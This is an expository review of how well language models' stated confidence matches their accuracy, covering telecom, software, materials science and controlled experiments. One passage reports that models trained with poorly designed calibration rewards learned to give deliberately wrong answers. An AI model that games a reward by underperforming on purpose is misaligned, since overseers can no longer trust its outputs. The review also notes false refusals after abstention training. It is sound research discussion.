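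The 4B model's result on TeleQnA is the other outlier. Its ECE of 0.400 doesn't follow the error rate, as the ECE does in the other seven results, and its reduction is unusually large. An ECE that high is possible with only 4s and 5s as long as accuracy is no higher than 80%, but the range of 17% to 44% is the better estimate of what repeated review achieved.

### Accepting answers automatically

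Saenko and colleagues also use the averaged scores to sort answers into tiers, and suggest that engineers accept answers in the top tier, called Platinum, without checking them. This is a more practical test of the method than the ECE, because it depends on whether high-scoring answers are correct.

Answers in this tier were right 73% of the time for the 12B model and 78% for the 27B model. If 1,000 of them were accepted automatically, 270 from the 12B model or 220 from the 27B model would be wrong. These accuracies are only a few points above each model's accuracy on all its answers, so selecting this tier improves accuracy only slightly. In hydraulic engineering, selecting the answers that got GLM-4-32B's top rating gave about the same gain, with one rating per answer.

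A small accuracy gain in the accepted tier can still be worth having if the remaining answers contain many more errors. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall, and its accepted tier holds half its answers and is right 73% of the time. The other half is then right 67% of the time, so an engineer who checks 100 of those answers will find 33 errors, compared with 30 in 100 answers picked at random. Finding those three extra errors requires several reviews of every answer. The benefit would be greater with a larger accepted tier, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer answers. If the tier held 80% of the answers at the same 73% accuracy, the rest would be right 58% of the time and 100 checks would find 42 errors.

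The study also had the 4B model review the 12B model's answers. The top tier was right about 73% of the time, which the 4B model could not reach with its own answers. Saenko and colleagues conclude that checking is easier than answering and that a small model can cheaply screen a large one's work. However, the 12B model's answers were better to begin with, and its own reviews also produced a tier with 73% accuracy. The comparison would have to account for the difference in the answers to show that the small model was a good reviewer.

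Accepting answers automatically would also go further than some telecom systems do. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation* (2026) describes a model that reads logs from an O-RAN network, looks for the cause of a fault and proposes small configuration changes. An operator must approve each change before it takes effect. A wrong timer value can do more harm in a live configuration, where it can cut off service, than in a conversation.

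### What does CSAT stand for?

Saenko and colleagues illustrate their method with a TeleQnA question that asks what CSAT stands for, which tests recall more than reasoning. The general-purpose model chose option 3, "Coexistence Support for Access Technologies", with the explanation that the term concerns coexistence between LTE and other radio systems. It rated its confidence 5, but the answer was wrong, and the reviews gave it an average of 1.66.

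This counts as a success in the scoring, but the critique behind the score is wrong. According to the critique, CSAT stands for customer satisfaction, and no technical concept in cellular networks has this abbreviation. Saenko and colleagues accept this in their commentary and call the acronym non-existent.

The term CSAT does exist. It stands for carrier-sensing adaptive transmission, a method for LTE-U, a form of LTE that uses the same unlicensed frequencies as Wi-Fi. *Extending LTE into the Unlicensed Spectrum* (2017) describes how it works and credits Qualcomm with proposing it. The base station listens to the channel for between 0.5 and 200 milliseconds to measure Wi-Fi traffic. It then alternates between transmitting for up to 20 milliseconds and staying silent for at least 1 millisecond. Wi-Fi devices wait until a channel is free before they send, so they can use the silent periods.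 The base station transmits for a smaller share of the time when there is more Wi-Fi traffic.

CSAT also made it into a specification. *Wi-Fi Coexistence with Duty Cycled LTE-U* (2016) notes that the specifications of the LTE-U Forum, an industry group, officially introduced CSAT as the way to access the channel. *When Machine Learning Meets Spectrum Sharing Security* (2022) adds that CSAT needs only minor changes to 3GPP's carrier aggregation protocols, which let a phone use several frequency bands at once. This is almost certainly what CSAT means in the question.

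The rejected answer was therefore closer to the truth than the critique. Its wording was wrong, but it correctly placed CSAT in the field of coexistence between radio systems, where, according to the critique, the term isn't used. A review based on the same mistake would probably have rejected "carrier-sensing adaptive transmission" too. The low score resulted from a gap in what the model had learned, and the answer happened to be wrong.

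A low score for this reason is still a useful signal for an engineer to look the term up. The explanation is more dangerous than the score because it is specific and sounds authoritative. An engineer who read it might conclude that there was nothing to look up, or that the acronym was a misprint.

The other two published examples involve errors or evidence that a reviewer can find in the text itself. In the ORANBench example, the question asks which measurement counts a certain kind of uplink data received over a certain interface. The correct option is a long code name that abbreviates those same terms. The model matched each abbreviation to its term, and every review scored the answer 5. A reviewer can confirm this match without any prior knowledge of the measurement.

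In the srsRANBench example, the model had to give the number of bits that enter a modulator for the broadcast channel. It repeated the calculation 16 × 2 = 32 several times, found that 32 wasn't among the options, and chose 512 as the closest reasonable value. The reviews had an average rating of 2.0 and included the correct objection that nothing in the working supported 512. The baseline's single rating was 3, which also gave some warning.

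The three examples suggest that self-review is likely to work when the error is visible in the answer itself, such as a calculation that doesn't lead to the chosen option or an explanation that contradicts itself. If the model has never learned what an acronym means, it needs the specification, because rereading its answer won't supply the missing fact. Three chosen examples can't establish how often each kind of case occurs.

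### Other telecom evidence

Hou and colleagues tried a similar repeated review with older and smaller models, as part of a system that decides whether a model or a human expert should answer a telecom question. A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters answers first. The system then prompts it separately to act as an impartial telecom expert and give the probability, from 0 to 1, that an AI assistant's answer is correct. It repeats this with ten variants of the prompt, using the mean of the ten figures as the model's confidence and their variance as a measure of how much relevant knowledge the model lacks. If the variance is too high, the question goes to a larger model with 7 billion parameters, and the procedure is repeated. If the variance is acceptable but the confidence is too low, the question goes straight to a human expert.

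The system sets its confidence thresholds using 100 questions with known answers, so that the overall error rate stays below a target with 95% probability. This guarantee holds however badly calibrated the scores are, provided that later questions resemble those 100. If the scores are poor, the system sends more questions to the expert. In tests on TeleQnA, it met its target error rate of 30%. Confidence derived from the models' internal probabilities led to fewer errors than the repeated reviews did.

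When Hou and colleagues set the target below the larger model's own error rate of about 30%, most questions went to the human. This fits with the small gain in Saenko and colleagues' top tier, since scores that separated right from wrong answers well would let the system keep more of the questions. But part of the cause is the caution of the statistical test. With 100 questions and the study's settings, a pair of thresholds passes only if

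exp(−2 × 100 × (target − observed error)²) ≤ 0.01

which requires the observed error to be about 15 percentage points below the target. For a target of 30%, the system can make at most 14 errors on the 100 questions. For a target of 10%, not even a perfect record would be enough, and every question goes to the expert.

Hou and colleagues set the cost of a human answer at 10 units and the cost of one call to the small model at 1.5, so ten reviews cost 15 units, more than a human answer. These units are only a convention, and an hour of an engineer's time costs far more than ten calls to a small model. Still, anyone who proposes repeated review should compare it with other uses of the same number of calls.

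Confidence can also be measured by how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment*, did this with ten answers per question, using the same two Qwen2 models on the four-option questions in TeleQnA. The small model was well calibrated, though slightly underconfident. Gemma 3's overconfidence therefore doesn't mean that every measure of confidence fails on telecom questions. A small model's answers can contain useful information about its uncertainty even if its stated ratings don't. The two studies used different models and different selections of questions, so we can't tell from them whether agreement or repeated review is better.

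Gemma 3 is no longer a good guide to how accurate telecom models are. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, publishes a leaderboard for a set of telecom tests that includes TeleQnA. *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (Middle East AI News, 2026) reports that TelecomGPT-R1, an open 27-billion-parameter reasoning model, took first place in June 2026 with an average of 89.6%. *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* (Powell) reports that a later AT&T model, built on Gemma 4 with extra training on telecom documents, then took the lead, and that the top three models all had such training.

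The 89.6% leaderboard average covers more tasks than the three sets in Saenko and colleagues' study, so it is not directly comparable with the 78% in their best top tier. The difference is still large enough to suggest that a team with access to a newer telecom model would avoid more errors by switching to it than by adding reviews to Gemma 3. It is harder to predict whether repeated review would help the newer models. They make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may come mostly from missing facts, such as the meaning of CSAT, which a model reviewing its answers from memory is least able to catch.

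## Software and materials science: correcting confidence by rescaling and by training

A developer can run a language model's code against a set of tests and see within seconds whether it works. A team can therefore quickly collect hundreds of answers with known results and use them to measure and correct the model's confidence. Rescaling, a form of recalibration, converts each confidence with a formula without changing the model. Training changes the model so that it gives confidences that better match its accuracy.

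### Three early code models

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now obsolete. The models filled in a missing line in 1,988 functions from open-source Python projects, wrote 1,044 short functions from descriptions, and repaired 3,120 one-line bugs. An answer normally counted as right if it passed all the tests, but 3,000 of the bugs had no tests, so their repairs had to match the known fix exactly.

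Tests are a good but imperfect check. About 7% of the lines that GPT-3.5 reproduced exactly still failed, because some tests depended on network conditions or the order in which they ran. About half of the lines that passed the tests differed from the original, so exact matching would have counted them as wrong.

The raw confidences matched accuracy poorly. GPT-3.5's lines of code passed the tests 33% of the time overall, and only 52% of the time when the average token probability was above 90%. Stated confidence was no better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 on the same task.

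### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling corrects a confidence p in two steps. It converts p to log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero and certainty is infinitely far away, and then applies a straight line and converts back:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

The number a stretches or shrinks the differences between confidences, and b moves them all up or down. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the values of a and b that make the known results most likely.

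In the earlier example of 100 answers, the model was right on 75% of those it gave at 95% confidence and 50% of those it gave at 60%. The fit gives a = 0.433 and b = −0.175. For a confidence of 95%, z is 2.94, which the line converts to 1.10, giving a corrected confidence of 75%. A confidence of 60% becomes 50%. The formula can also correct confidence levels that weren't in the sample, so 80% becomes 60% and 99% becomes 86%. Those two corrections depend on the assumed shape of the curve, because the sample has no answers at those levels to check them against.

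Temperature scaling is simpler. It drops b and divides z by a single number T, the temperature. With T = 2.5, 95% becomes 76% and 60% becomes 54%, which is nearly as good here. If a model assigns probabilities to several options, the method divides each option's score by T before turning the scores into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, but it can never move a single confidence from above 50% to below it. Temperature scaling therefore could not have corrected GPT-3.5's line completions, where confidence was mostly high but two-thirds of the lines failed. Platt scaling can move a confidence across 50%, because b shifts the whole scale.

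Neither method improves the ranking of answers, just as recalibration left the AUROC of the 100 answers at 0.60. After Platt scaling, the log-odds of two answers differ by a·(z₁ − z₂), so their order stays the same as long as a is positive. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the fitted value of a is close to zero, and every answer gets a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy.

Changing the order of the confidence scores requires extra information, which can be as simple as the subject of the question. With a separate rescaling curve for each subject, a confidence of 95% on a question about standards might become 60%, while 80% on a question about hydraulics might become 75%.

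### What rescaling achieved on code

Across all their models, tasks and kinds of confidence, Spiess and colleagues cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of that improvement is hollow, as the results for GPT-3.5 on line completion show. The skill score in the last column compares a Brier score with that of a forecaster who always gives the overall accuracy:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the constant forecast)

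| Source of the confidence | Raw ECE | Raw Brier | Brier after Platt scaling | Skill after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Product of the token probabilities | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Stated confidence | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Length of the code | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Always 33% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Rescaling halved the Brier score of the stated confidence, but only by replacing almost every figure with 33%, an effect Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". It did the same for the length of the code, which they included as a deliberately naive baseline. The token probabilities, by contrast, contained some information about which lines would pass, and rescaling made it usable. They report that the German weather service regards a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. The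 best result from rescaling alone was 0.15, for one set of short functions, and no result on bug repair was above 0.05.

Giving the model evidence about its own record helped more. Spiess and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a completed line of code was correct and included five earlier completions with their test results. With five random examples, the skill score after rescaling was zero. With the five most similar to the line in question, it was 0.15, about twice the best figure in the table. The similar examples helped because they changed the ranking of the answers by confidence, which rescaling can't do.

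### Questions from developers' conversations

Developers also ask models for facts, such as what a library function returns by default. In *From Conversation to Evaluation*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that such questions made up 39.6% of the software tasks in a sample of real conversations with ChatGPT, more than requests to write code (32.3%). The conversations were hard to grade because many questions had several good answers, so Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 3,000 of them, along with related web pages, and had it write short questions with a single answer. Models then filtered the questions, and at least two people checked each one. The resulting set, SimpleDevQA, has 5,529 questions in English, Chinese and Russian.

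About half the questions are hard, meaning that at least one of four strong models got them wrong. On this half, the accuracy of 21 models ranged from 39% for CodeLlama-7B to 72% for o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues also asked some models to state their confidence after each answer. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model, but all were overconfident. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether this test used all the questions or only the hard half, on which any model would look more overconfident.

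These confidence figures are too high, but answers with higher figures tend to be correct more often, so rescaling the figures with a fitted curve could turn them into probabilities that better match accuracy. Rescaling would not help with GPT-3.5's stated confidence in its code, which did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. The difference may arise because these models are newer, or because a model can judge a short fact more easily than an edge case in a program.

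### Fine-tuning on crystal structures

In materials science, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CARAT*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B (trained it further on examples from one field) to answer questions about crystals. Qwen3.6-27B is an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model trained this way works from the crystal's structure or copies an answer that its input already contains. They described each crystal in eight formats, from a bare chemical formula to a full list of atoms, neighbours and symmetries, and trained the model on 65,536 examples in each format. The test had 1,024 questions about 562 other materials.

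Accuracy was 96% with the fullest description and 54% with the formula alone. Part of that gap came from the model copying answers from the description. On symmetry questions it scored 100% when the description named the symmetry group, and 71% when Wu and colleagues left the symmetry fields out of both the training and test data. Missing evidence did not always make the model cautious. In one example, an atom's twelve neighbours were all cobalt, but when Wu and colleagues removed the list of neighbours, the model made up oxygen neighbours and answered "oxygen".

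They also trained the model to recognise when a question lacked the evidence to answer it. False refusals, where the model declines a question it has enough evidence to answer, rose to 4.26% of such questions. All the answers the model gave in that test were right, so the refusals caused the whole loss of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues' results on confidence are a side finding. These results include wrong answers, so they must come from other cases. The ECE fell, but confidence on wrong answers stayed high. This can happen when accuracy rises but confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model gives 98% confidence to every answer and training raises its accuracy from 70% to 95%. Its ECE falls from 0.28 to 0.03, but its remaining errors still have 98% confidence. An engineer would see fewer errors but couldn't use the confidence to find them.

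### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

The training in CARAT was mainly meant to improve answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models only to predict whether they would be right. The models gave their confidence before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and they answered without written working.

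The procedure had three steps:

1. For each training question, record the probability that the original model assigns to the correct option. This is the model's accuracy on that question, from 0 to 1.
2. Train a copy of the model, with a small added component that outputs one number, to predict that accuracy from the question and options alone.
3. Test the predictions on topics that were not in the training set.

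The copy can no longer answer questions, so a team using this method would run the original for answers and the copy for confidence. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training to 0.73 after training. Some of the gain may come from reading the confidence off a number instead of asking for it in words, but every model improved on every set of questions.

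Yax and colleagues then examined what the models had learned. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with how concentrated the original model's probabilities were on a single option, whether right or wrong. With M options and probabilities pᵢ,

concentration = 1 + (Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln M

This is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. It measures much the same thing as agreement across samples, without the need to run the model repeatedly. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

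| Test questions | Trained confidence and accuracy | Trained confidence and concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, topics not in training | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, a type not in training | 0.99 | 0.84 |

In arithmetic, the confidence tracked accuracy almost perfectly. The new questions were multiplications by a single digit, and the training set had included single-digit additions and harder multiplications, so the model had been trained on its own record on very similar problems. In medicine, a new topic such as ophthalmology was further from the training data, and the confidence mostly reflected concentration. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also reflected concentration when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Over 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the confidence followed concentration instead of accuracy.

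### Errors that a model repeats

Concentration is a reasonable guide to accuracy because a model that has learned the right answer gives it consistently, but a model can give a wrong answer just as consistently. If it puts 90% on one of four options and splits the rest evenly, the concentration is 0.69 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy on that question is 90% if the option is right and about 3% if it is wrong. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the level of a pure guess, although on many questions the model reliably picked the same wrong option and its accuracy was close to zero.

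Even well-calibrated confidence can fail to identify errors that a model repeats consistently. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with near-total agreement across repeated attempts and gets 850 right. The best confidence estimate based on agreement is 85% for every answer, which is perfectly calibrated. But because the 150 wrong answers get the same score, no acceptance threshold can separate them from the right ones. In a field where the model has learned more false or outdated facts, the same agreement might mean that only 60% are right.

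Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because a model can come to believe false statements in its training text as firmly as true ones. Their evidence comes from small models answering without writing out their reasoning, and larger reasoning models may catch more of these errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 general-knowledge questions and compared each answer with three further samples. All three samples repeated the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, but they show that the two measures can fail on different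 answers.

Repeated self-review has the same weakness, as the CSAT example from telecom showed. A better test is to change the question so that the right answer changes too. Wu and colleagues did this with 882 pairs of crystal questions. Both questions in a pair gave the same four lists of neighbouring atoms and differed only in a reference telling the model which list to use. The correct answers were different, but a model already fine-tuned on crystal descriptions gave the same answer to both in 95.6% of pairs, so at least one answer was wrong each time. Asking either question ten times would not have revealed this. After they trained the base model on this kind of question, it gave the same answer to both in only 0.11% of pairs, and its accuracy was 99.9%.

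An engineering team could test a calculation the same way by changing the load or the span. For a limit set by a clause, it could ask about two editions known to give different limits. If the answer doesn't change, the model is probably not using the detail that was changed.

### How post-training affects confidence

Most users can't control how a model is trained, but its training determines how they should interpret its confidence. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually through instruction tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct responses.

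OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known early example of post-training making a model's calibration worse. Accuracy on multiple-choice exams barely changed, averaging 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained model, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that post-training can damage calibration without any loss of accuracy.

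Studies disagree about which training step harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback added little further damage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of one Mistral model. The base and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on people's preferences between answers was not. It suggests this is because the first two were trained with a proper score, which rewards honest probabilities, and preference training does not use one. The two studies used different models and training data, so both could be right about their own cases.

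Poor calibration after training on human feedback can be easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected one such model with a single temperature of 2.5, which worked on several different tasks. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't fix. The models in Müller and colleagues' study that put nearly all their probability on one letter may be examples.

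### Rewards for honest confidence

Reasoning models learn largely from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, and the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence at all. Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a change called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the model states a confidence q with each answer and loses the Brier score of that confidence:

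reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q²

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

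The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a badly designed reward can reward a model for deliberately giving wrong answers. The table gives the expected reward for honestly reported confidence under four schemes.

| True chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier score only | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier |
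|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Under the Brier score alone, a model scores better by giving an answer certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, than by honestly attempting a question it might get wrong. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus twice the Brier penalty, the same is true of every question the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such rewards learned to do this selectively, and that well-designed rewards prevented it. They also built rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to err in the direction punished less. In engineering, underconfidence is usually the less harmful error, since it leads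 to an unnecessary check instead of an undetected mistake.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. None of these methods gives a model facts it lacks. A calibration reward applies only to questions in the training set, and Yax and colleagues' results suggest that on unfamiliar questions the learned confidence will again depend mainly on consistency. Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics and on questions about supplied documents, so their work doesn't show how such models would behave on questions about, say, a national building code.

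### When the field or the model changes

A correction fitted to one kind of coding task can do harm on another. Spiess and colleagues found that a Platt curve fitted to one set of short functions worked almost as well on a second set as a curve fitted to that set. When they applied a curve from line completion to short functions, the average ECE was 0.54, against 0.08 with a curve fitted to short functions. The confidence was the product of the token probabilities, which shrinks as the code gets longer. At 97% per token, the product is 74% for ten tokens and 5% for a hundred. The line-completion curve failed because a low product means something different for a whole function than for a single line.

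A team that moves from hydraulics to industry standards therefore needs known answers from the new field to fit a new curve. In Spiess and colleagues' tests, it could take more than 64 of them before rescaling helped. The team should also check that confidence is still generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, since a new curve cannot correct this. If the team trained the model to predict its own accuracy, it also needs new training questions and should look for errors that the model repeats.

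When the model changes, the team can keep its questions and their correct answers but must collect new responses and confidences and refit the curve. This applies even if the new version has the same name and accuracy, because post-training can change confidence without changing accuracy. Smaller changes, such as to the prompt or search access, also matter. When Meyer and colleagues used an equivalent prompt to ask for confidence in the same answers, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% acceptance threshold. Web search raised models' scores on SimpleDevQA by 13.2% on average, so a curve fitted without search would no longer match their accuracy.

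## Controlled tests: hard questions, longer reasoning and a model's own answers

Studies in hydraulics, telecom and software show that models' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy, but they seldom isolate the cause. The hydraulic comparison of DeepSeek and GLM, for example, could not separate the effect of model size from the effects of maker and training. General experiments can vary one factor at a time, such as the difficulty of the question, the length of the reasoning or the supposed author of the answer. Few use engineering questions, so applying their results to technical work takes judgement.

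### Harder questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable result afterwards. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the gap depended heavily on the questions. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. On easy science questions, o3 was underconfident, with 98% accuracy and 83% confidence.

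These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which changes only the difficulty. Each question gives an American's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within a set margin of the truth, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the actual chance of success for a guess g and a margin r:

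P(within r years) = Σ from k = g − r to g + r of P(death at age k, given survival to the stated age)

With a margin of 1 year, confidence averaged 34.2% and the actual chance was 9.6%, so the models were overconfident by 24.6 points. With a margin of 20 years, confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. The actual chance rose by 82 points between the two margins, but confidence rose by only 46.

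Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only through an imperfect impression of how hard the question is. Confidence therefore changes less than accuracy, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured it as the rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best achievable chance of success. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73 and the five reasoning models 0.17. Some reasoning models may have remembered the life tables, since an automated check found strong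 signs of this in 71% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still had a slope of 0.18.

The difficulty of a LifeEval question is also easy to see, because the question includes the margin. A question about sampling distances in a dam's filter layer gives no sign of whether the standard changed last year, so confidence on technical questions will probably follow difficulty less closely than it did on LifeEval. In the hydraulic test, DeepSeek scored 14 points lower on industry standards than on power systems, and the hard-easy effect suggests that its confidence fell by less.

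*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam, which is closer to professional work. The models recognised the very hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the model had rated easy. This could matter in engineering, where briefs often contain data that a calculation doesn't need.

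The effect was still large in a late-2026 model on extremely hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks with web search and computing tools. An audit kept the 87 problems that were clear and had still been open when the model made its forecasts.

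| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated chances add up to about 54 solutions, but it settled nine of the open conjectures, so its forecasts were too high by 51 percentage points on average. Selection explains some of this, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates above 50% will keep many whose chances it has overestimated and discard those it has underestimated. The forecasts were more useful for ranking problems than as probabilities. Their AUROC was 0.71, though with nine successes that figure is uncertain by about 0.1 either way. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

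Around the same time, the related GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on a different task, detecting AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the model's average confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.1 points, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Describing a model as well calibrated is therefore not very informative without naming the questions it was tested on.

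Low accuracy doesn't always lead to overconfidence. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with 27% accuracy and 17.5% average confidence. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly overconfident, with 11% accuracy and 14% confidence, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far more so, with 5% accuracy and 43% average confidence. Some models may have lowered their confidence enough because naming one author among so many is obviously hard.

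### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models do better on LifeEval, but they can still be confidently wrong. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Their confidence was often above 85% even when they were wrong. This overconfidence barely affected calibration on two older question sets, where accuracy was over 90%. Calibration was much worse on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA, where every model scored below 40%.

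Part of this follows from how ECE is calculated, as it did for Gemma 3 on telecom questions. When an overconfident model's confidence barely varies, its ECE falls whenever its accuracy rises. Across the five question sets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini and close to −1 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude's was −0.69, which suggests that its confidence adapted more to the questions.

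Mei and colleagues also ran Claude and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from the lowest to the highest level raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose by much more. The ECE also rose with effort on the questions that the models got wrong at every level. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence, and its rise means that the models became more confident in wrong answers.

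ffrench-Constant and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from GPT-5, which they ran at three effort settings in their Confidence Bench test:

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |

The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy and discrimination, improved clearly from Low to Standard but not from Standard to High. The change in ECE was smaller than the variation between runs at the Low setting. So the extra reasoning probably helped GPT-5 mostly to separate right answers from wrong ones, and did little to change the match between confidence and accuracy, which is what Mei and colleagues measured.

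The types of question probably explain much of the remaining difference. Half of Confidence Bench consists of calculations and spatial puzzles, where working through the steps can correct an error. SimpleQA tests recall of facts, which a model either has learned or hasn't. Extra reasoning that raises accuracy can reduce overconfidence even if the model gets no better at judging its answers, but reasoning that only makes the model surer increases overconfidence. GPT-5 is also newer than the models that Mei and colleagues used, and the two studies can't separate that effect from the effect of the questions. The results support using a higher effort setting to calculate a deflection, but not to recall a clause limit.

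*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the harmful cases. A model settles on a hypothesis in its first few lines, each later step builds on it, and the model's confidence then reflects how consistent its working is. This is plausible, but the paper's data are poor evidence for it. The test used 47 trick questions, and only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed the comparison. Its ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports overconfidence above 25 points at every reasoning level, which is incompatible with an ECE of 0.015 because ECE cannot be smaller than the overconfidence on the same answers.

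A reasoning model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity just before the answer. On factual questions, the classifier's confidence was well calibrated, while the models' stated confidence was too high. Training Qwen3-14B to state the classifier's values cut its ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar question sets and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones.

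Results in specialist fields are less encouraging. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten methods of estimating confidence from a model's internal activity or the text of its reasoning. The comparison used 347,496 pieces of reasoning from six models, in areas including medicine, finance, law and mathematics. The best AUROC was 0.672 and the best ECE was 0.148, but no method achieved both.

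### A model's own answers

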